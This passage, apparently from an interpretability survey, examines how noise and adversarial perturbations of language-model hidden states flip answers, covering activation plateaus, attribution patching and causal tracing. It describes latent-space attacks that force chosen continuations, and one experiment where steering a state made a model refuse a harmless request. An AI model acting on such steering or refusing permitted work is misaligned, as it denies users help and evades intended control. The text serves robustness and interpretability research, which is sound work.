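Most flips came from near-ties in several experiments that disturbed a model in other ways. In the batching experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, every flip occurred in the 4% of steps where the top two logits were closest. *Precision on Demand* (2026) compared a model's token choices at high and low weight precision over 36,724 steps. A small margin predicted which choices would differ, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.959. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) slightly reworded French questions and found that most answers that went from correct to incorrect had small margins.

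Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also showed that changing the margins is enough to change the flip rate. After they fine-tuned a model to widen the margin between its top two logits, batching caused 35% fewer token flips, although the largest rounding errors were no smaller. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the disturbance was weaker.

For a large set of questions, the average flip rate depends on how many of them are close to a tie. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, and derived the approximation

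$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the change in margin, and $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of decisions per logit of margin. The factor of one half is there because only changes towards the tie can flip an answer. With Gaussian noise and a gradient of the same length for every question, this becomes

$$F \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma\|g\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

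which is also the result of averaging the two-answer formula over evenly spread margins. Suppose 10% of questions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest have larger ones. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\|g\| = 0.5$, the flip rate is about 0.2%, and nearly all the flips come from margins below 0.15. A question set with twice as many near-ties would have twice the flip rate at the same site.

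### Reporting the change in margin

To avoid this confusion, researchers can record the margin before and after each noise draw. For each site and question, they can report the mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$ of the change in margin, alongside the flip rate. For small noise, $s/\sigma$ estimates $\|g\|$, the site's influence on the margin.

Suppose noise of a fixed size shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 1 at site A and 0.05 at site B. If A is tested on a question with a margin of 2 and B on one with a margin of 0.05, the noise flips the answer 2.3% of the time at A and 16% of the time at B. Judged by flip rate, B looks about seven times as important as A, even though noise at A moves the margin 20 times as much.

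Testing both sites on the same questions solves part of the problem, because the more influential site should then have the higher flip rate. But if every question has a margin of 10, neither site will produce flips, and only the changes in margin will show the difference. For a similar reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences over accuracy for exploratory patching. Several components may each contribute to an answer without any one being enough to change it, and a yes-or-no measure may attribute the whole effect to whichever component crosses the threshold.

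They also warn that a logit difference can change because either logit moved, so it helps to report the two separately. If noise lowers both logits by 3, the margin stays the same even though the model is less likely to give either answer.

Measuring small margins also requires enough numerical precision. Felicio found that logits in bfloat16 fell on a grid with a spacing of 0.0625 to 0.25, so a margin of 0.05 would not be visible. For the typical combination of model and text, about 1.2% of steps had an exact tie. Felicio therefore recomputed the logits with a 32-bit output layer before analysing margins.

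### Finding an adversarial direction

In the simplest adversarial search, the researcher runs the model normally, computes the gradient of the margin at the site by backpropagation, and moves the hidden state one step of length $R$ against the gradient.

In a real model the gradient changes along the way, so the initial direction may not be the best one. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

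$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_R\left(\delta_k - \eta\,\frac{\nabla m(h+\delta_k)}{\|\nabla m(h+\delta_k)\|}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step length. If the total perturbation becomes longer than $R$, the projection $\Pi_R$ shortens it to $R$ without changing its direction. The researcher repeats the search with different values of $R$ to look for the smallest perturbation that flips the answer. The length of the shortest one found is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a search can fail even when a perturbation that flips the answer exists.

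The smallest perturbation also depends on how the researcher measures size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a robustness claim has to specify the norm as well as the radius. If the limit applies to the largest change in any coordinate instead of the perturbation's total length, the best single step changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in whichever direction lowers the margin.

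Researchers have used these searches on hidden states mainly to make models more robust. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) used projected gradient descent to perturb the residual stream at the prompt's tokens, then trained the model to behave well despite the perturbation. Perturbing several layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation's size, usually worked better than perturbing one. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) set the limit to a fixed fraction of the activations' length to make layers comparable.

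Adversarial changes to activations can control much more than one answer. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the vectors for the first few tokens of a text, just after the embedding layer, to make models produce a chosen continuation exactly. Changing one token's vector could control up to about 100 output tokens, and the number of output tokens controlled grew in proportion to the number of vectors changed. In a model with 70 million parameters, each changed vector controlled about 24 output tokens, whereas controlling a single output token by replacing input tokens required about eight replacements.

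Fort measured how much output an attacker could control, not the shortest perturbation that flips an answer. Still, if changes to the first token of an unrelated text can determine what follows, then finding that some adversarial perturbation at a site flips the answer is weak evidence that the site normally matters to the answer. Comparing the length of the shortest such perturbation across sites is more informative.

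### Gradients as a substitute for noise

For very small noise, the gradient can replace the noised runs, because the standard deviation of the margin change divided by $\sigma$ approaches $\|g\|$ as $\sigma$ approaches zero. One backward pass computes the gradient at every site for a given question, so the earlier sweep of 1,600 sites and 50 questions would take 50 forward and backward passes instead of 1.6 million noised runs.

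Attribution patching uses the same shortcut to estimate the effect of activation patching. If a patch would replace an activation $a$ with $a'$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot(a'-a)$$

where $M$ is a score such as the margin. The gradient's length measures sensitivity to random noise, but attribution patching measures sensitivity to one particular change. A site with a long gradient can still have an attribution score near zero if the patch is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

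These estimates are reliable only when the perturbation is small enough, and real patches are often too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between the estimated and actual effects of patching. On average, the estimates were about twice the actual effects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors in gradient estimates across five model families, mostly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest actual effects in each experiment, the average error was 7% of the range of effects on a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B, but 69% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. In one experiment on GPT-2, a head that ranked 7th by its actual effect ranked 27th by the gradient estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that just four components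 accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2.

Gradient scores are therefore useful for choosing which sites to test, provided the researcher also tests some low-scoring sites to check whether any are critical.

### Where the formula fails

A gradient can miss an important site because of saturation. An attention head uses a softmax to turn scores into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight close to either end responds very little to small changes in the scores. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.999. Lowering that token's score by 6.9 reduces the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.007. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturation as a cause of false negatives in attribution patching, and proposes computing the change in attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps.

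Curvature causes a different error. The next term in the approximation is

$$m(h+\delta) \approx m(h) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the margin. With Gaussian noise, the last term averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures over all coordinates. The gradient's contributions from different coordinates mostly cancel under random noise, but curvature of the same sign adds up. In the worked example, an average second derivative of just −0.0007 per coordinate would lower the mean margin from 2 to about 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.5, the flip rate would be 16% instead of 0.003%.

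A researcher can detect this by reporting the mean change $b$, which would be zero if the margin responded linearly. If the changes are still roughly normal, a better prediction of the flip rate is

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{m+b}{s}\right)$$

Repeating the test with half as much noise is also useful, because the gradient's contribution to $s$ should halve, while a mean change caused by this second-order term should fall to a quarter.

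Curvature also limits the proof that random noise must be $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the decision boundary is nearly flat over the whole distance random noise has to travel. In the worked example, this would require a radius of curvature of at least 82,000, more than a thousand times the length of the state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their estimates were accurate for the image classifiers they tested.

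Most of the relevant curvature comes from later parts of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Adding the second-order term reduced the error on the number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.6%. But on a name-recall task in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single correction, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

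Normalisation can change the margin a lot without flipping the answer. Suppose the noise is added at the final position after the last layer, where only a rescaling of the state and a linear readout remain. Noise with $\sigma = 4$ makes the state in the worked example about 4.1 times as long, so the rescaling divides both logits by that factor. The average margin falls from 2 to 0.49, and the margin's standard deviation under the noise also falls from 2 to 0.49. The flip rate is still 16%, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

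Most questions also have more than two possible answers, and the answer with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. A competitor 2 logits behind with a gradient of length 0.5 takes a perturbation of length 4 to reach, while one 3 logits behind with a gradient of length 1 takes a perturbation of length 3. An adversarial search should therefore compare $m_j/\|g_j\|$, the logit gap divided by the gradient length, for every plausible competitor $j$.

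With random noise, the number of competitors matters more as the noise increases. Suppose that, besides the strongest competitor, 100 others each have a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 0.5. At $\sigma = 1$, each has about a one-in-a-billion chance of overtaking the correct answer. At $\sigma = 4$, each has a 6.7% chance, and if their margins changed independently, at least one would almost certainly overtake it. Felicio found that flips in which a third token overtakes the leader grew faster with the size of the disturbance than the two-token account predicts.

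In practice, the margins are unlikely to change independently. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) found that, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small number of directions accounted for most of the average effect on the final state. Many competitors may therefore rise and fall together, so random noise would have fewer separate chances to flip the answer than there are competitors.

Calculating the margin of every competing answer separately does not guarantee a good prediction. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions in a Qwen model, and the linear estimate predicted failures less well than the original margin alone.

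## Why do random directions often change so little?

Random directions often change the output little partly because a random vector has only a small component along the gradient of the margin. But in experiments on real hidden states, the output barely changes at first and then changes quickly once the perturbation passes a certain size. The small component alone doesn't explain this pattern, since it would make the output drift steadily as the noise grew. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau and still disagree about what causes it.

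### Rotating a hidden state in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose hidden states have 768 numbers. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Run the model on ten tokens of web text and record the last token's hidden state after the first layer.
2. Draw a random target vector from a normal distribution that resembles the distribution of real hidden states.
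3. Rotate the hidden state towards the target by a chosen angle, keeping its length fixed.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the clean run.
5. Repeat with larger angles, then do the same starting from a random vector instead of a real hidden state.

The comparison in step 4 used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

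$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ in the two runs. When the rotation started from a real hidden state, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a plateau that did not appear with random starting vectors.

A 40-degree rotation is large. To turn a state that far, random noise must be about 0.84 times as long as the state, which is more than four times the level that Jerge and Evans chose for their main experiments. But the rotated state's component along the original direction is still 77% of its length.

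These early results came from a short project, and Heimersheim warned that the first one might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely off-distribution. They matter now mainly because later work on newer models started from them.

### How flat is the plateau?

Some of the flatness comes from the KL divergence itself. If a perturbation changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z$, then

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

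where the variance weights each token by its clean probability. Halving the change in the logits cuts the divergence to a quarter, so any curve of this kind starts flat, even if the logits respond in exact proportion to the noise.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the divergence still followed a step-shaped curve when they perturbed the final layer, just before the model computes its logits, although no later layers remained to dampen the perturbation. When the team instead measured how far the last layer's hidden state moved, the plateau remained, but it turned out to be a gentle slope followed by a steep one.

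An answer can flip even on a plateau in the KL divergence if the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose these are 0.41 and 0.40, and noise swaps them. The answer changes, but the divergence is only about 0.0002. Conversely, if noise lowers the top token from 0.99 to 0.60 and raises its competitor from 0.01 to 0.40, the divergence is about 0.46 and the answer stays the same.

### Stable regions between two prompts

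*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* looked at what lies beyond the plateau, using two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". It moved the last token's state after the first layer in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other.

When the two prompts had different likely continuations, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped partway along the path between their hidden states, and then stayed close to the second's. The difference between the logits of the two predicted words followed much the same curve, so crossing the boundary between regions changed the prediction. This connects the regions to flips more directly than the KL divergence does. In the smallest model, pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of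 "dust", gave nearly straight lines, probably because both states lay in one region.

The experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone.

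These regions are also much larger than the pieces that a network's individual units divide the space into. On the way from one prompt to the other, hundreds or thousands of units switched sign, but the output usually jumped only once. The study found similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Directions towards other real states

In their second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real hidden states towards either other real states or random vectors with similar statistics. The output changed at a smaller angle when the target was a real state. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the directions it uses to represent information.

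In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. The direction from a state $x$ towards a target $t$ is $t - x$, so a step along it adds some of the target and subtracts some of the original. They replaced this direction with the difference between two unrelated states, $t_1 - t_2$, which does not involve $x$. They tested layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens.

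With the new directions, it made very little difference whether $t_1$ and $t_2$ were real states or random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the second result. It is unclear why the subtraction mattered so much, since the old real and random directions both contained it. Lee and Heimersheim used only straight-line perturbations. In a rotation, the part of the direction along $x$ drops out anyway, so their correction accounts better for the straight-line result than for the rotated one.

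Random directions that matched the covariance of real states still changed the output more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Real states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and evenly drawn noise has much of its length along the second kind.

This matters for noise tests, because the usual Gaussian noise is evenly drawn and is therefore a mild perturbation for its length. To match the covariance $\Sigma$ of real states at a site, a researcher can draw a standard Gaussian vector $g$ and use

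$$\epsilon = r\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Sigma^{1/2}g}{\|\Sigma^{1/2}g\|}$$

which has the same length as before, $r$ times that of the state. A site that survives evenly drawn noise may not survive this.

### Building artificial states

If plateaus surround only real states, we should be able to find out what a vector needs to have one. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions, called latents, correspond to the features a model uses.

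They built one set of artificial states by replacing each active latent in a real state with another that is active about equally often. For a second set, they also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then perturbed real states of GPT-2 small towards artificial states from each set and recorded how long the perturbation was when the output changed fastest. A typical state was about 56 units long.

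| Target | Mean length at the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real state | 20.6 |
| Artificial, with matched frequencies and angles | 21.7 |
| Artificial, with matched frequencies only | 24.8 |
| Random vector with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 |

By this measure, the second set of artificial states was a good imitation. But these directions also came from subtracting the original state, so Lee and Heimersheim's criticism applies to them too. The better imitations also lay closer to the starting state, which made them look more effective. When Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted for distance, most of the better imitations' advantage over the simpler ones disappeared.

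Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed each type of starting state, real or artificial, towards random vectors and recorded when the last layer's state had moved by 20 units. Real states withstood the most noise. The better imitations withstood about as much as random vectors did, and the simpler ones withstood less. A plateau evidently depends on some property of real states that a list of latents, with their frequencies and some of their angles, leaves out.

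### Where plateaus arise in the network

A 2025 analysis of GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the MLPs. In a repeat of the two-prompt experiment, fixing the MLP outputs at their average over the path removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs in the same way barely changed them. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave nearly the same curves as the original, so the plateaus don't depend on normalisation.

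Each layer flattened the plateau slightly and sharpened the boundary, so the effect grew with the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement.

An invented example shows how weak effects in each layer can together nearly erase a small perturbation. Let $a$ be the fraction of the way from one state to the other. Suppose every layer replaces $a$ with $3a^2 - 2a^3$, which moves values below one half towards 0 and values above it towards 1. A state that starts 30% of the way along is at 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after four. A state that starts at 45% is still at 26% after four layers.

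The build-up over layers makes it hard to compare sites at different layers. Noise at layer 2 passes through many more MLPs than noise at layer 20, so the early site can have a lower flip rate even if its contents matter just as much. Comparing sites at the same layer avoids this problem.

Newer models may have an additional mechanism. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. But GPT-2 and Phi models don't show this pattern, so it can't explain the plateaus in GPT-2.

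### Are random directions just irrelevant?

The researcher Lawrence Chan suggested in a comment on the 2024 report that the results might need no special theory. If a model stores information along particular directions and reads it back along the same ones, a small random perturbation would hardly change what the model reads.

This is the $\sqrt{d}$ argument again. It probably explains why chosen directions are so much more effective than random ones, but it doesn't explain the plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel applied the same kind of random perturbation to real states and to random vectors, and it had little effect only on the real states. If random perturbations did little only because most directions are irrelevant, the starting point should not have mattered.

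### Does computation in superposition require error correction?

Heimersheim and Mendel ran their experiments to test a theory. Many researchers think that models represent more features than their hidden states have dimensions, which is called superposition. If so, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature also produces a weak false signal, called interference, along the directions of many other features.

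*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how a network could calculate with features stored in superposition. But errors can accumulate. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. This noise can be ignored in a network with a single computing layer, but a deeper network has to suppress it.

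Thresholds are one way for a layer to filter out interference between features. Suppose 30 features are active with strength 1 in a space of 768 dimensions, and their directions are random. An inactive feature then typically receives interference of about $\sqrt{30/768} \approx 0.2$. A layer that responds only to signals above 0.5 ignores most of this interference.

A model whose features activate only above a threshold would also ignore most small random noise. A perturbation of length 0.5 along one inactive feature reaches the threshold. A random perturbation must be about 14 units long to change a typical feature by 0.5, and by then many features are crossing their thresholds at once. The theory therefore predicts a plateau with a sudden jump at its edge.

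Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a sharper test. If a model suppresses noise but preserves features, a perturbation along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large mixture of two. They described the response to a perturbation $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions, the $w_i$ are their sensitivities and $F$ converts the sum into a change in the output. If $p = 2$, a mixture does as well as a single direction, once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. If $p$ is above 2, single directions have an advantage.

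Each candidate feature was the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for pairs of these directions, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.02 for random directions. It was also 2.02 for averaged differences between unrelated prompts, which have realistic statistics but no shared concept. The result for matched prompts held in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

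The controls are good, and the second one addresses the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found in the earlier work. But the effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, a perturbation along an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as one along a single direction to leave the plateau, or about 5% larger at $p = 2.3$. Extending the formula to an even mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions, far more than the experiment tested, gives a factor of only 1.7, whereas the linear argument gives 64. Error correction of the measured strength would therefore explain only a little of the gap between random and chosen directions.

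Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their figure for $p$ is too low because their candidate directions only approximate the real features. In a toy network with known features, they measured $p$ between 3 and 3.4, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were somewhat misaligned. Their argument is reasonable, but even at $p = 3.4$ the factor for 4,096 directions would be only about 5.5.

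The test also doesn't establish that models compute in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with having far more features than dimensions. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions with a high $p$ that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Or is a working model simply stable?

Chan, who co-authored the theory of computation in superposition with Mendel and others, also objected that a model that works well has to be stable around real inputs. For instance, the same exam question might follow several different sets of worked examples, and each set would produce a slightly different hidden state. The correct answer is the same every time, so a good model's output cannot depend much on those differences. Training does not require the same stability around vectors that never occur.

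This explanation does not require superposition. It predicts plateaus around real states, none around random states, and none in untrained models. The experiments confirmed all three predictions.

Heimersheim replied that the argument was reasonable but lacked an explanation of how a model stays stable. The perturbation might have persisted through every layer, with only the final conversion to probabilities hiding it. A quick test counted against this. When Heimersheim perturbed layer 12 instead of layer 2, the difference between real and random starting states disappeared, so the layers in between had to be contributing to it. Heimersheim concluded that some form of error correction was still needed, but conceded that it did not have to be the kind that superposition requires.

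The two positions are compatible. Chan's argument gives a reason for training to produce plateaus, and the compounding effect of the MLPs plausibly explains how it does so. Only the advantage of single features over mixtures specifically favours the superposition theory, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a general learned robustness. They also raise the possibility that real states lie on a lower-dimensional surface and that later layers push nearby states back onto it.

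### Plateaus in newer models

The most detailed recent evidence is from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, they started from a hidden state, followed a circle of states of equal length, and measured how much a few layers stretched or compressed each part of it. Where the layers compress the circle, nearby states move closer together, so perturbations shrink.

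Real states lay in compressed regions, or basins. Along the circle through two real states, the layers pushed the two apart by stretching the region between them, which formed a barrier. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance generally had no barrier between them and shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an area under the ROC curve between 0.938 and 0.984.

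The stretching around real and artificial states looked much the same over a single layer and differed only over several layers, which fits the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large. Finlayson and colleagues also inserted artificial states and followed them through the network. Real states usually grow from layer to layer. Many of the artificial states shrank at first, but after more layers their growth resembled that of real states. This looks like correction, although a vector can return to a normal growth rate without recovering the information it has lost.

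They then tested whether the basins affect what a model writes. Adding a suitable vector to the hidden states of English text makes Llama produce Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of web text, 8.2% of next tokens were still in other scripts at the best fixed strength. Adjusting the strength for each token, to put its state at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, reduced this to 6.6%. The improvement is modest, but it came from information about the basins alone, so the basins are not just a by-product of the measurement.

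This suggests that a perturbation's effect depends on where it moves the state as well as on its size. A push into a neighbouring basin can change the output even when random noise of the same size leaves the state in its original basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single token's state into the basin associated with refusals made the model refuse a harmless request.

### Noise can leave a trace without changing the answer

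Later layers do not always remove noise completely. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* shows that models can give correct answers while information about the noise is still present. It tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, including Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model read two sentences, one with noise added to its activations, and then had to pick out the disturbed sentence. Its choice could not have depended on the noise if later layers had removed it completely. Once the noise was strong enough, all eight models reached an accuracy of around 80% or higher, and most reached 100%.

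The same noise barely affected answers to ordinary questions. For example, when the prompt asked which of two sentences was about animals, accuracy stayed above 95% over a range of noise levels at which the models could already locate the disturbance. Someone who ran a noise test with only that question would have found almost no flips and might have concluded that the noise had no effect, even though it determined the answer when the models were asked to locate the disturbance.

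The study ruled out some simpler explanations. The models did not just favour the disturbed sentence, because they would then have failed the ordinary questions. In most models, the noise also did not lower the probability they gave the sentence. When a single sentence was disturbed at the highest noise level that left ordinary answers intact, most models reported a disturbance at least 95.9% of the time, compared with at most 12.6% when there was none.

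Because this noise entered at every layer, later layers had less chance to remove it than in a test of one site. But disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better, so a trace of the noise can survive the remaining two thirds of the network. A single random vector may be much harder to notice. In the concept-insertion experiment described earlier, random vectors had almost no effect on average.

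Models differed widely in how much noise they tolerated. Seed-OSS-36B still answered ordinary questions with noise at a standard deviation of 0.27, while the limit for Mistral-Small-24B was 0.004.

When noise flips no answers, a researcher can find out more by recording the later hidden states as well. At each layer $l$ after the intervention, the relative size of the remaining disturbance is

$$\frac{\|\tilde h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}$$

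where $\tilde h^{(l)}$ is the state in the noised run and $h^{(l)}$ the state in the clean run. Because hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, this ratio can fall even if nothing cancels the noise, so the researcher should also report the distance on its own. If the distance shrinks towards zero at every position the noise could have reached, later layers have removed the disturbance. If it persists while the margin stays the same, the noise is still there but has no effect on this particular answer.

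## How does the test differ from causal tracing?

The direct noise test adds Gaussian noise to one hidden state and checks whether a correct answer becomes wrong. Causal tracing starts with a run in which Gaussian noise has already made the answer wrong, then checks whether restoring one clean hidden state corrects it. Both methods can produce a map of important layers and token positions, but a site that stands out on one map may be missing from the other.

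### The three runs

Meng and colleagues ran each prompt in three ways:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researcher saves every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the tokens in the landmark's name, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays clean.
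3. **Restored run.** The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces the hidden state at one site with the saved clean one.

Two differences in the probability of the correct word summarise the result:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The total effect (TE) is the damage that the noise does. The indirect effect (IE) of a site is how much of that damage its clean state undoes. Meng and colleagues used ten noise draws per prompt. Across the 1,000 facts, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was the 18.6 percentage points mentioned earlier, and these were the average indirect effects at the last token of the subject's name:

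| Restored component | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One hidden state, at layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers, at their peak | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 1.6 |

The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for the hidden state, an average probability of 15.0% after restoration, which would be a gain of about 6.5 points. The best layer varies between prompts, and choosing it separately for each one raised the average probability to 19.5%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the layer that scores best out of 48 on a given prompt does so partly by chance.

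A second group of influential states appeared at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. This was expected, because the model produces its answer from there. Attention mattered more at that token, and restoring ten layers of it raised the average probability from 8.5% to 16.5%.

Indirect effects at different sites do not add up to the total effect. For example, the hidden states after layers 15 and 16 at the same token are nearly the same running sum, so restoring either one undoes much of the same damage.

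### One prompt, opposite results

Suppose that a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 80% in the Space Needle prompt, and that noise on the landmark's name cuts this to 5%. The invented figures below compare two sites:

| Experiment | Last token of the name, middle layer | "downtown", layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing: probability of "Seattle" after restoring the state (5% without) | 60% | 5% |
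| Direct test: probability after adding noise to the state (80% without) | 75% | 10% |

The first site passes the tracing test but fails the direct one. Its clean state is enough to bring "Seattle" back, but the model can answer without it because the other tokens of the name also carry information about the landmark. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found this kind of redundancy in a causal trace of a prompt about the Space Needle. In the earlier layers, restoring the hidden state at any one of the three name tokens recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". A direct test would disturb one of these states and leave the other two clean, so the model could easily still answer "Seattle".

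The results are reversed at the second site, the state at "downtown" after layer 2. This state holds information about what the sentence requires next but very little about the landmark. Noise on the landmark's name hardly changes it, so restoring the clean version has no effect. But strong noise on the state itself removes information the model needs.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch like the one at "downtown". The 8-billion-parameter model in the study switches from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. When the researchers took the final token's state from a run with noise on the phrase and inserted it into a normal run, the switch to French disappeared at every layer they tested. Restoring the clean final state in the noised run recovered little of the switch in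 the earliest layers. Recovery rose mainly between layers 3 and 7, where attention gathers information about the phrase at the final token. Corrupting the final position also impaired the model's general abilities, which may explain part of the lost French.

Tracing can only find states that contain information the input noise removed, so the choice of tokens to corrupt affects which ones it finds. Zhang and Nanda showed this with GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the second "John", Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three heads. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause, they detected all three with five of six combinations of corruption method and metric.

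The two methods also usually measure different outcomes. The indirect effect in causal tracing is a gain in the correct answer's probability, which can be large without making the model answer correctly. If restoring a state raises "Seattle" from 8% to 17% while "Chicago" has 20%, the model still answers "Chicago". To compare tracing with a direct test, researchers should count how many restored runs give the correct answer.

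Both methods also create unnatural combinations. A direct test puts an unnatural vector into an otherwise normal run, while tracing puts a normal vector into a run full of damaged ones. Using tracing, Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring the clean MLP output of a single middle layer usually weakened the French response, by 5 to 20% of the total effect. They attribute this to the mismatch between the clean output and its corrupted surroundings, rather than concluding that those MLPs suppress French.

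### Why restoring several layers at once inflates the peak

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. The 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the 8.7 points for restoring a single hidden state.

Restoring a window of layers can recover more than restoring each layer separately. If the researcher restores only the MLP output of layer 15, the MLP at layer 16 still receives a mostly corrupted residual stream and adds a corrupted output to it. With a window that includes both layers, the researcher also replaces layer 16's output with the clean one, which prevents this new damage. Several layers may also perform a step together that none of them can perform alone.

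Measuring the outcome as a probability adds to the inflation. Suppose that the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" to 1%, and that restoring each of five layers raises its logit by 1. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 2.7%, a gain of 1.7 points, so the gains from five separate restorations add up to about 8 points. Restoring all five together raises the probability to 60%, a gain of 59 points.

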